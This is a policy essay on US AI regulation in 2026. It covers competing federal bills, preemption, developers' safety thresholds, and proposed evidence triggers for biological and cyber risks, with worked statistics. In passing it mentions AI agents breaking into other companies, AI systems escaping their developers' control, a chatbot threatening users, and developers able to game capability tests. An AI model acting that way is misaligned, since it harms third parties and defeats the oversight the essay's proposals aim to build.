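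*AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) describes how the warnings brought attention to existing bills. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal cited the agents' break-ins when they asked for a vote on their plan for a federal testing programme, writing that "industry-led evaluations are not enough". According to the U.S. Senate text, their bill would use the test results to recommend standards and licensing requirements to Congress, so it would gather evidence before regulating. A letter from a coalition of advocacy groups, published by ARI (2026), cited both the summer's incidents and whistleblowers' accounts, and asked for binding safety standards written by the government rather than the companies.

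*Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported on 10 September that senators from both parties might introduce a bill within a week. Majority leader John Thune and Ted Cruz, both Republicans, were negotiating it with Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat. According to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), their draft would have required developers to design models with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. It would also have let the government block unsafe models, though companies could have challenged a block in federal court.

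By 29 September the talks had stalled. Cruz and Klobuchar said the committee would not act before the November election (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). "I'm frustrated by that," Cruz said. A narrower Senate measure had appeared a few days earlier that would require certain AI companies to disclose more, with enforcement by the FTC (Gold, 2026, *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more*). In the House, eleven AI bills had cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the floor by 17 September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

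Much of the dispute behind the failure was over preemption, in which a federal law overrides state laws, rather than over whether the danger was real. The June draft behind the FRONTIER Act would have blocked state laws on AI development for three years, and the Senate draft would also have overridden state AI laws. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on Cruz's committee, opposed preemption if the federal standard was weak. The Alliance for Secure AI, a safety group, praised the June draft's attention to catastrophic risk but opposed it for the same reason, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Bullock called that draft the best federal framework yet proposed, but thought its preemption clause would make it do more harm than good.

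Supporters of preemption also have a reasonable case. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports that the FRONTIER Act's Republican sponsors wanted to avoid a patchwork of state rules and give companies clear ones. A developer that sells one model nationwide gains little from preparing slightly different documents for several states. More evidence of danger will not settle how much power the states should keep.

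### What the opponents argue

In a social media post, President Trump called the idea of AI destroying humanity a "hoax" and asked when the leaders of an industry had ever demanded regulation that would bankrupt them. On existing law, he wrote, "We already have tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power over these companies!" The post appears in Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026).

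He is partly right about regulatory power, since his administration had forced a model off the market in June. He is much less convincing on criminal power, because existing offences rarely cover careless developers and no court has yet convicted an AI company over a user's attack. His suspicion of the companies is reasonable, because large developers can afford to comply with rules that would burden smaller competitors. But the warnings also came from current and former employees, not all of whom stand to gain from such rules.

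House Speaker Mike Johnson thought the fears were overstated and said of the companies, "They can self-police, they can self-regulate." He warned that the United States would lose its lead over China under a moratorium on AI development.

The concern about China is serious, but it is a reason to oppose a moratorium, which none of the main bills would impose. Pre-release tests and incident reports would slow American developers much less. But self-regulation, as Amodei worries, leaves careful companies paying for safeguards their competitors can skip. Senator Thom Tillis, a Republican who rejected the word "hoax", suggested a compromise in which the industry would write its own rules first and Congress would turn some of them into law.

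Other Republicans objected less to regulation than to its timing. The Senate majority whip, John Barrasso, pointed to a crowded calendar. Senators said that three current proposals were not moving: Kennedy's kill-switch bill, Hawley's safety bill and Bernie Sanders's proposal to ban superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*).

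### Voluntary commitments and a deadline for auditors

While Congress argued, AI companies made voluntary commitments to be more open about how they develop frontier models. ARI's coalition called these a step forward but said they would reach "only as far as tech companies will allow them to". Senator Adam Schiff made a similar point in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026). He liked the idea of independent monitors inside AI companies but wanted a law to require them everywhere. The companies that most need monitoring may be the ones that refuse to sign a voluntary agreement.

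OpenAI has since backed compulsory audits, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the White House's SI Force, a group working on advanced AI, told frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December.

No federal statute appears to require such auditors, so demand for them probably depends on companies remembering what happened in June. The value of the audits will depend on what the auditors examine. An auditor hired in a hurry, with no common standard to apply, could do little more than check whether a developer kept its own promises, as in Illinois.

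### The FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE AI bills

The bills became much stronger after the election. Trahan revised the FRONTIER Act in November. The Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and the Republican Celeste Maloy released an outline of the SAFE AI Act on 19 November and a full draft about two weeks later. Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service.

All three bills would set up a new regulator in the Commerce Department, and none would override stronger state laws. Hashim and colleagues call that "a remarkable shift in what's politically acceptable", given that the June draft would have blocked state laws for three years.

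| | FRONTIER, revised | MONITOR | SAFE AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests models | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators working inside the companies |
| Who can block a model | The government | The government, by refusing approval | The Commerce Secretary |
| What a developer needs before release | No binding federal safety standard to meet | Government approval | A model that meets government safety standards |
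| Party support | Democratic sponsor | Democratic sponsor | Both parties |

The most important difference between the proposals is who bears the burden of proof. Under MONITOR, a regulator could withhold approval if a result was as unclear as those of Anthropic's biological tests of Mythos 5, until the developer produced better evidence. The July version of FRONTIER would have let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, but an ambiguous test result probably would not prove such a risk. SAFE would combine both approaches by requiring models to meet standards in advance and letting officials use emergency powers against what Rep. Jacobs called a "serious and immediate danger" (Office of Rep. Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

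Each option has a drawback. Licensing could keep a useful, harmless model off the market because nobody can prove it is safe. An emergency power allows the model's release but relies on officials to recognise the danger in time. Government testers would be more independent than verifiers paid by the developer, but CAISI would need many more staff to put evaluators inside every leading company.

SAFE would also let CAISI limit how quickly a developer's models gain new abilities, and make developers liable when their models take unintended actions that harm other people. That liability would suit a case like the Hugging Face attack, but it would do much less for the victims of a terrorist who had asked a model for advice, because their harm would come from the user's deliberate act.

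The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost as soon as SAFE became law, but most of SAFE's other duties would begin 18 months later. In February, the AI Security Institute estimated that the length of cyber tasks models can complete was doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, models could handle tasks about 14 times as long by the end of those 18 months. Some delay is unavoidable, since the regulator would have to write standards and hire people who understand them.

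All three proposals and the DNA-screening bills will lapse on 3 January 2027 if they have not passed. Democrats will then control Congress, but the president has shown little interest in signing such a law.

### Which evidence led to which response

| Event | Kind of evidence | Response | Delay | Binding force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hackers in Milwaukee, 1983 | Near miss | First federal computer crime law | A little over a year | Binding |
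| Mail-order plague bacteria, 1995 | Near miss, alongside two terrorist attacks | Controls on shipments | Almost a year | Binding |
| Anthrax letters, 2001 | Five deaths | Ban for some groups, then registration | Six weeks, then nine months | Binding |
| Claude Opus 4 and o3, spring 2025 | Developers' tests and an expert report | SB 53 | About five months | Binding, mostly on disclosure |
| Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Capability tests and a withheld model | Executive Order 14409 | Eight weeks | Voluntary |
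| Bypass of Fable 5's safeguards, June 2026 | Researchers' report | Export controls on two models | Within three days of launch | Binding, for 19 days |
| Attack on Hugging Face, July 2026 | Incident with little damage | AI Kill Switch Act | One week | None unless it passes |
| Staff warnings, September 2026 | Insiders' testimony | Letters and Senate talks | Days | None |
| Summer incidents and expert warnings, 2026 | Mixed | SAFE AI outline | About four months | None unless it passes |

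The fastest binding response relied on existing law. When officials received the report on Fable 5, they used export controls because those were available, even though the controls were poorly suited to the problem. Governments tend to respond to sudden evidence with whatever powers they already have, which is a reason to decide beforehand what those powers should be.

The table cannot show that weak evidence explains the lack of a federal AI law, because the older laws were also less demanding. Making it a crime to break into a government computer required no new agency and threatened no major industry. The FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE bills would create a regulator with power over some of the most valuable companies in the world. Compulsory DNA screening is closer to the plague case because the gap is obvious and the affected industry largely wants it closed, so a screening law may have the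 best chance of passing before a disaster.

The events of 2026 also influenced what the bills cover. Jacobs and Schiff pointed to AI systems that had escaped their developers' control, and the kill switch and SAFE's liability rule deal mainly with that danger. Criminals and spies had used AI in far more of the serious incidents reported since 2025, but those incidents led to fewer proposals. Cruz, by contrast, wrote that his talks with Klobuchar and Thune concerned catastrophic biological and nuclear risks.

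## How to set evidence thresholds for new rules

When researchers bypassed Fable 5's safeguards in June 2026, officials used export controls because they had no better tool for the problem. A trigger is a finding or event, specified in advance, that starts a legal or policy response. If Congress had already set one, it could have chosen the response without hurry, and Anthropic would have known which results would lead to it. Setting a trigger means deciding what to measure and how much proof to require. The trigger also has to take effect early enough, because laws take time to pass and open-weight models soon catch up with closed ones.

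### Six kinds of trigger

| Trigger | Example | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | A model completes a simulated network attack | Danger before anyone is hurt | Abilities that testers fail to draw out, and changes in what attackers want |
| Failed safeguards | Testers get past a model's filters | A dangerous model whose protection has stopped working | Open-weight models, whose users can remove any safeguard |
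| Incident | An AI agent breaks into another company | Problems nobody thought to test for | The first catastrophe, and attacks nobody detects |
| Estimated risk | Expected harm above $1 billion a year | Combined changes in skill, motive and defences | Anything the modellers guessed wrongly |
| Computing power | Training above 10²⁶ operations | Large models, before any test | Small models with dangerous abilities |
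| Date | A duty that begins on 1 January 2028 | Delay by companies or regulators | Changes in the danger before that date |

Computing power is the easiest of these to check but a poor guide to danger. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, written in February 2025, defends using it to trigger light duties such as registering a model with the government. If the threshold is wrong, some companies do unnecessary paperwork, but the same mistake would do much more harm if crossing the threshold meant a ban. A law could therefore use computing power to decide which developers have to test their models, and the test results to decide which models need stronger safeguards.

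A trigger based on failed safeguards needs a rate, such as the share of expert attempts that succeed within a fixed number of hours. If one successful bypass were enough, almost every model would set off the trigger. A fixed date is the trigger least closely tied to the danger, but nobody can dispute whether it has arrived. It works well as a backstop. For example, a default standard could take effect if a regulator has not written its own by then.

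### If-then commitments

Most work on triggers concerns AI capabilities. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea of if-then commitments in 2023, explained them in a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment. Under such a commitment, if an AI model has capability X, safeguards Y must be in place. If the safeguards are not ready, the developer delays release, and if necessary further development, until they are.

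Karnofsky's main example of an if-then commitment applies if a model can advise a malicious person so well that they have a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophic weapon. The developer could then release the model only in ways that would reliably stop a determined attacker from getting such advice. It would also have to store the weights where terrorists were highly unlikely to steal them. A developer that could not do this should not even keep the model.

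People can agree on a commitment to add safeguards when a capability appears, even if they disagree about when, or whether, it will. Someone who expects the capability next year expects the safeguards then too, while someone who thinks it will never appear gives up little except the cost of testing.

Testing is the hard part, because nobody can let novices try to build a real weapon. Besides laboratory trials with harmless pathogens, Karnofsky suggests having a human expert play the part of the AI to find out where advice helps most. The cheapest substitute is an exam. A model that does badly on one is probably a poor adviser, but doing well doesn't prove it is a good one.

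Exams are better at showing that a model is far from the threshold than at showing that it has crossed it. Karnofsky proposes a buffer, with safeguards becoming compulsory when tests suggest that the capability is near. Testers also have to try hard to get the best performance out of a model, since a different prompt or an extra tool can reveal an ability they missed. Exam scores can also overstate a model's ability if it has memorised the answers.

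### What happened when companies reached their thresholds

By December 2025, twelve AI developers had published frontier safety policies, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Nine set capability thresholds, nine gave conditions for halting a release, and eight for halting development.

OpenAI's policy has two levels. In biology, a model is "High" if it gives novices meaningful help, compared with the tools of 2021, in creating a known threat, and it then needs strong safeguards before release. A model is "Critical" if, for example, it could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, and it then needs safeguards even during development.

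These levels have affected real products. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reports that ChatGPT Agent, released in July 2025, was rated High for biology. In April 2026 OpenAI rated GPT-5.5 High for cyberattacks, added safeguards and started a programme for vetted users. Anterola and colleagues contrast this with Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced about two weeks earlier and which did better on the same simulated attack. Anthropic withheld the model, but its policy did not require this because it had no cyber threshold.

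A harder test came in August, when OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in its next model, Astra. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported that the company was soon rewriting its framework and that its new monitoring carried a computing overhead of about 20 percent. OpenAI released Astra on 3 September. Its *Safety overview* (2026) calls Astra its first Critical model and describes significantly strengthened protections. In October, OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* included a heading about "resuming frontier training", which suggests that the company had paused some training.

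The threshold therefore seems to have led to expensive precautions. But OpenAI alone decided which precautions were enough, and it was revising the rules just as they began to constrain it.

Anthropic, by contrast, loosened its commitments before reaching its highest thresholds. Its original policy implied that it would pause if it could not keep risks acceptable, except in an extreme emergency. The second version widened the exception to include cases where a competitor was passing the same thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Version 3.0, from February 2026, dropped the implied pause. Anthropic (2026) explained that pre-set capability levels had turned out "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so Anthropic could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing did not show that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial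 was inconclusive, and by the time such trials finished, stronger models were available.

In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, GovAI researchers Williams and Freund describe a further problem with the old policy. Anthropic had a reason not to declare that it had crossed a high threshold, because crossing one would have meant very costly safeguards or a pause. Williams and Freund were at first critical of the change but came to think that honesty about what the company would do was better than a promise it would not keep. They still object that Anthropic largely sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact.

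The wording of a threshold can also change. In April 2026 the higher of Anthropic's two biological thresholds covered models that could "significantly help" capable teams make weapons far more damaging than COVID-19. Anterola and colleagues report that Anthropic conceded many models already met this threshold if it was read literally. In May the company revised it to "better track the threat model of concern", according to its change log (Anthropic, 2026). By July the test was whether a model could replace one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists (Anthropic, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4*, 2026).

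The old wording was too loose, because a good library would also count as significant help. But a company should not be able to rewrite a legally binding threshold as its own models reach it.

### Why few thresholds became law

Lawmakers have mostly required companies to set thresholds without saying what they should be, as California did in SB 53. The EU's Code of Practice is somewhat stricter. It requires a company's risk levels to be measurable and at least one to be beyond what its model has reached, but it still lets the company choose the levels.

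During the argument over SB 1047, the bill that California's governor vetoed, Transformer, a publication on AI policy, favoured having companies write their own commitments and governments enforce them, over purely voluntary commitments or ones written by governments. Its reason was that nobody yet knew which abilities to look for or how to test for them. That was reasonable at the time, but it means two developers can both follow the law while taking action at very different levels of danger.

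Anthropic had hoped that reaching a threshold would persuade governments to act. It says this didn't happen partly because the results were ambiguous and partly because the political climate favoured competitiveness. There was also no regulator ready to certify a result. A law that applies only if a model can help a novice build a weapon has no effect until somebody has the authority to decide whether a model meets that condition.

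### How much proof to ask for

In the best-known academic call for evidence-based AI policy, Bommasani and 16 co-authors argued in 2024 that the risks "should meet a high evidentiary standard" before governments adopt policies that are hard to reverse. Andreessen Horowitz has similarly demanded that regulators first understand AI's marginal risk.

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* replies that a high standard is not neutral, because some risks are much harder to study than others and companies control much of the evidence. In 2023, for example, Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened some users, but the company never published a report on what went wrong. An unprecedented disaster also has no earlier cases to learn from. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before it was destroyed during its tenth launch.

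The reply also argues that industries demand proof as a delaying tactic, as tobacco companies did. It reports that five of the seventeen academics had for-profit ties that their article did not list. Those ties are a reason to read the article carefully, but they do not refute it. Weak evidence can also lead people to exaggerate a danger. The experts who forecast Active Site's laboratory trial, for example, overestimated how well novices would do.

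Its more useful argument separates two kinds of rule. Substantive rules restrict what a company may do, like a ban on a food ingredient. Process rules make it record and disclose things, like a nutrition label. A lack of evidence can be a good reason to postpone a substantive rule, but it is a reason to adopt a process rule, because a process rule produces that evidence. It also counters companies' legal incentive not to record dangers.

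This answers the demand for evidence well for disclosure, but it helps less with deciding when to move from disclosure to restrictions. The two sides disagree less on that question than they seem to. Bommasani and colleagues also wanted a blueprint matching possible conditions to policy responses, which Transformer noted is nearly the same as an if-then commitment.

Marginal risk is a sound idea, but it can mislead if the baseline is poorly chosen. OpenAI's High threshold in biology compares a model with the tools available in 2021, and Anthropic's July policy suggests comparing it with a world that has only the best models of 2023. If a regulator compared each model only with the one before, danger could build up without any single release looking important. Ten releases that each raised an attacker's chance of success by 10 percent would together multiply it by about 2.6.

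A fixed baseline is better for judging whether society needs a rule, but a current one is better for judging whether restricting a particular model would help. Restricting one more commercial model will achieve little if an equally dangerous open-weight model is already available.

### A rule for deciding when to act

How much proof to demand should depend on what is at stake. A rule is worth adopting if

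probability × harm × share prevented > cost

The probability is the chance of the disaster in a given year, and the share prevented is the fraction of the expected harm that the rule would remove. The cost covers compliance, enforcement and any useful work that the rule blocks. Rearranging the terms gives the lowest probability that justifies the rule, which is the cost divided by the product of the harm and the share prevented. The table shows this threshold for two invented rules.

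| Harm if the disaster happens | Cheap rule: costs $50 million a year, prevents 20% | Expensive rule: costs $20 billion a year, prevents 50% |
|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 25% a year | Never worthwhile |
| $10 billion | 2.5% | Never worthwhile |
| $100 billion | 0.25% | 40% |
| $1 trillion | 0.025% | 4% |

Bommasani and colleagues are right that a policy needs more evidence when it is more burdensome and harder to reverse. But it needs less when the harm it would prevent is larger. For the same rule, a tenfold increase in harm cuts the required probability to a tenth, so a rule that imposes a light burden and guards against a very large disaster needs little evidence.

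The median expert in the 2025 survey put the chance of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people at 0.3 percent for 2028. At the value Righetti places on a life, 100,000 deaths come to over $800 billion, so the last row is a fair approximation. The cheap rule passes easily and would still pass narrowly if the forecast were ten times too high, while the expensive rule would fail even if the forecast were ten times too low. The forecast also covered laboratory accidents, so anyone applying it to a rule that stops only deliberate attacks has to lower the share prevented.

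The same numbers let us compare the savings and harm from waiting for a better study. Delaying the cheap rule by a year saves $50 million and adds $600 million in expected harm, while delaying the expensive rule by a year saves $20 billion and adds $1.5 billion in expected harm.

This method becomes unreliable when someone multiplies a made-up probability by an enormous harm. A disaster that would do $100 trillion in harm would justify the expensive rule if its probability were 0.04 percent a year, and no panel can reliably tell 0.04 percent from 0.004 percent. Lawmakers can guard against this by checking whether the conclusion would still hold if the probability were wrong by a factor of ten. They should also ask for evidence of what share of the harm the rule would prevent, which its supporters can easily take for granted.

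### Subtracting lead time

An evidence threshold should be based on the probability of harm when the rule takes effect, which may be years after the evidence appears. If a rule is meant to be in force before open-weight models reach some dangerous ability, lawmakers need warning before the best closed models reach it. The warning needed is the time to pass the law, plus the time for it to take effect, minus the time open models take to catch up. The AI Security Institute found that open models trailed the best closed ones by about seven months on one simulated attack.

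| | Ordinary federal law | A law as fast as SB 53 | Law already passed, waiting for its trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Months to legislate | 24 | 9 | 0 |
| Months to take effect | 18 | 3 | 2 |
| Minus months until open models catch up | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Warning needed before closed models reach the ability | 35 | 5 | None, with 5 months to spare |

The 24 months come from a concern raised in Transformer about how long Congress might take, and the 18 from the SAFE AI bill. The two months in the last column are an assumption about how fast a regulator could confirm a result and notify companies. SB 53 took almost nine months from introduction to signature, which is faster than should be expected of other rules, because it imposed mostly disclosure duties and California's legislature had already debated SB 1047.

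Thirty-five months is far too long. If the length of cyber task that models can complete doubles every 4.7 months, it grows about 175-fold in that time. To give 35 months' warning of an attack that takes a human expert 20 hours, the trigger would have to fire when models can complete a task that takes the expert about seven minutes, and a test that easy would not persuade anyone. The realistic choice is to pass the law first and have its stricter duties take effect only when the trigger is met.

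The calculation also assumes that the first company to build the model guards it well in the meantime. If it does not, attackers can use the closed model at once, and there are no seven months to subtract. American law also may not stop a foreign developer from publishing weights, in which case the trigger would mainly serve to warn hospitals, software makers and DNA suppliers. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls the present a "defender's window", in which AI may briefly favour those who repair systems over those who attack them.

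### Testing a proposed cyber trigger

Anterola and colleagues proposed one of the few triggers precise enough to check. It uses The Last Ones, the AI Security Institute's 32-step attack on a simulated company. A model gets a preset number of attempts, each with 100 million tokens. The trigger is met if the lower Clopper–Pearson confidence bound on the model's rate of completing the full attack is above zero.

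The Clopper–Pearson method puts a range around a success rate measured in a few attempts. For a 95 percent range, the lower bound is the true rate at which a measured rate at least this high would occur only 2.5 percent of the time. Anterola and colleagues added it to stop the decision from "turning on a single noisy draw".

A trigger that fires whenever the lower confidence bound on the success rate is above zero gives no protection against a single lucky run. With one success in ten attempts, the lower bound *p* solves 1 − (1 − *p*)¹⁰ = 0.025, which gives about 0.25 percent, so the trigger fires. The bound is above zero after one success in any number of attempts, so the rule is identical to "at least one success."

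Even a model that fails all ten attempts could have a high success rate. The upper bound on that rate, *p*, solves (1 − *p*)¹⁰ = 0.025, which gives about 31 percent. A model that takes over the network in almost a third of attempts would have about a 2.5 percent chance of failing ten times in a row.

The proposed trigger, a single success, treats a model that completes the attack once in a thousand attempts the same as one that succeeds every other time, though the first is much less dangerous. The proposal still has a reasonable defence, because one success proves that a model can complete the attack. Anterola and colleagues regard the move from a zero to a nonzero success rate as the important change, and think it is harder to dispute than a percentage somebody chose.

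A better version would require the lower bound to exceed a meaningful rate, such as 5 percent, which takes three successes in ten attempts or six in forty. The table shows the chance that each version is triggered.

| Model's true success rate | At least 1 in 10 (the proposal) | At least 3 in 10 | At least 6 in 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 0.01% | Under 0.01% |
| 5% | 40% | 1% | 1% |
| 20% | 89% | 32% | 84% |
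| 40% | 99% | 83% | Over 99.9% |

A threshold of three successes in ten attempts avoids false alarms but misses most models with a 20 percent success rate. Making forty attempts largely prevents both false alarms and misses. This would cost about $3,400, based on the roughly $85 that each run cost with Claude Opus 4.6.

Even if the official test allows more attempts, an attacker with a larger token budget may succeed where it found nothing. The Last Ones is also nearly out of date as a test, since GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview would both have met the trigger in April 2026. A statute should therefore name the body that chooses the test rather than the test itself.

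Anterola and colleagues would add higher thresholds for finding and exploiting real software flaws. One automated system has reported 203 confirmed, previously unknown flaws in open-source programs, so models may have partly met these thresholds too. They describe their basic trigger as "verifiable now but not yet enforceable", because no authority can compel the tests or penalise a company that ignores the result.

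### Who decides that a trigger has fired

A developer knows its model best but has the most to lose by declaring it dangerous. A verifier paid by the developer has a weaker form of the same conflict of interest. A government tester has less reason to hide a result, but it may lack staff or delay a finding that embarrasses an administration. Anthropic's own July policy recommends that third parties decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe, and whether those arguments are good enough. The most defensible arrangement is probably for a government body to run the decisive test and publish its reasons, with a right of appeal to a court.

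A company can influence the result no matter who runs the test. It could supply a version of the model that refuses dangerous requests, so that the test measures the model's safeguards instead of its ability. It could also prompt the model badly or stop after a number of attempts that favors the company. The regulator can prevent much of this by setting the number of attempts and the token budget, and by requiring access to the strongest version of the model with its refusals removed.

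Some secrecy about the test tasks is unavoidable, because published tasks end up in training data and a biological test may reveal which problems an attacker needs to solve. But a company cannot plan for a threshold it is not allowed to see. A regulator can publish the kind of task, the number of attempts and the triggering score, while keeping the tasks confidential and letting outside experts with security clearance check the tasks.

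### Duties that grow with the evidence

Anthropic's "zone of ambiguity", where test results are unclear, is a problem mainly for a trigger that leads to either no duty or a ban, because both are bad responses to an unclear result. Staged duties give the regulator an option in between. A model above the computing threshold would have to be tested. If the tests could not rule out a dangerous ability, the developer would need strong safeguards and could not publish the weights. The developer would need government approval only if the tests found such an ability.

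OpenAI's policy paper proposes a staged approach, with "consensus safeguards today" and stronger rules as capabilities evolve. Congress might pass the first stage and never return to the others. Writing every stage into one law would avoid that but make the law harder to pass.

The first stage should require the evidence that later stages depend on. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* lists 15 measures for doing this, including model registration, independent risk assessments, incident reports and whistleblower protection. California has since adopted versions of several. Anterola and colleagues want audit figures on how well identity checks and monitoring work in practice, which the list only partly covers.

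Restrictions should also expire unless a regulator or Congress renews them, since a dangerous ability may matter less once defences improve. An expiry date does not guarantee that a bad rule will end. Congress designed its 2002 terrorism insurance programme to last about three years, for example, but has kept renewing it. Some duties, such as incident reporting, should not expire, because officials need the evidence they provide to decide whether to renew the rest.

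### A sample biological trigger

A biological trigger could work in two stages:

- If a model scores above the median specialist on a confidential virology exam run by CAISI, its developer must maintain filters and account monitoring, may not publish the weights, and must pay for an independent laboratory trial.
- If people with biology degrees who use the model without safeguards succeed at least twice as often as an internet-only group at producing a harmless virus, and the difference is statistically significant, wider release needs government approval.

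If the trial has produced no clear answer after a year, the first set of duties lapses unless CAISI renews it with published reasons.

Developers could object that this is hardly a trigger. OpenAI's o3 outscored most virologists in April 2025, so the first stage would cover every frontier model immediately, and newer models would already have replaced the one tested by the time the trial's results came out. Both points are correct. For companies that sell access to their models, the first stage would be a standing rule that requires little more than the leading companies already do.

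Developers of open-weight models have a much stronger complaint, because an exam result would take away their normal way of releasing a model. A fixed deadline for the trial limits that loss but does not remove it. The doubling in the second stage is also a judgement. Anterola and colleagues looked for a defensible numerical threshold in biology and concluded that the evidence could not yet support one.

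### A sample cyber trigger

The cyber trigger can rely on a direct test. CAISI would give each new frontier model, running without safeguards, 40 attempts to take over a confidential simulated network on a fixed budget. It would replace the network at least once a year. Six or more complete takeovers would activate the trigger. The developer would then have 30 days to limit the model's strongest cyber abilities to vetted users, protect the weights against theft and let outside testers attack its safeguards. These duties would lapse after 12 months unless CAISI renewed them.

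Judging by the AI Security Institute's results, GPT-5.6 Sol would probably not have set off this trigger on the Zero Energy range, while GPT-6 Astra, which succeeded in all 11 completed runs, almost certainly would have. OpenAI had already planned to limit access to Astra's advanced cyber abilities to a group of testers at first, then widen it for defensive work. The law would have required that precaution of OpenAI and of competitors that might not have taken it otherwise.

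Security staff would object that the restriction falls on them too. A hospital's two technicians may never get through a vetting process, while a criminal can wait about seven months for an open-weight model of similar ability. This harm is serious, and it grows with every month the restriction lasts. CAISI could reduce it by approving hospitals, water companies and software maintainers in advance, so that they have access on the day the restriction starts. If CAISI cannot vet them quickly, the trigger could leave the most vulnerable organisations worse off than they would be with no rule.
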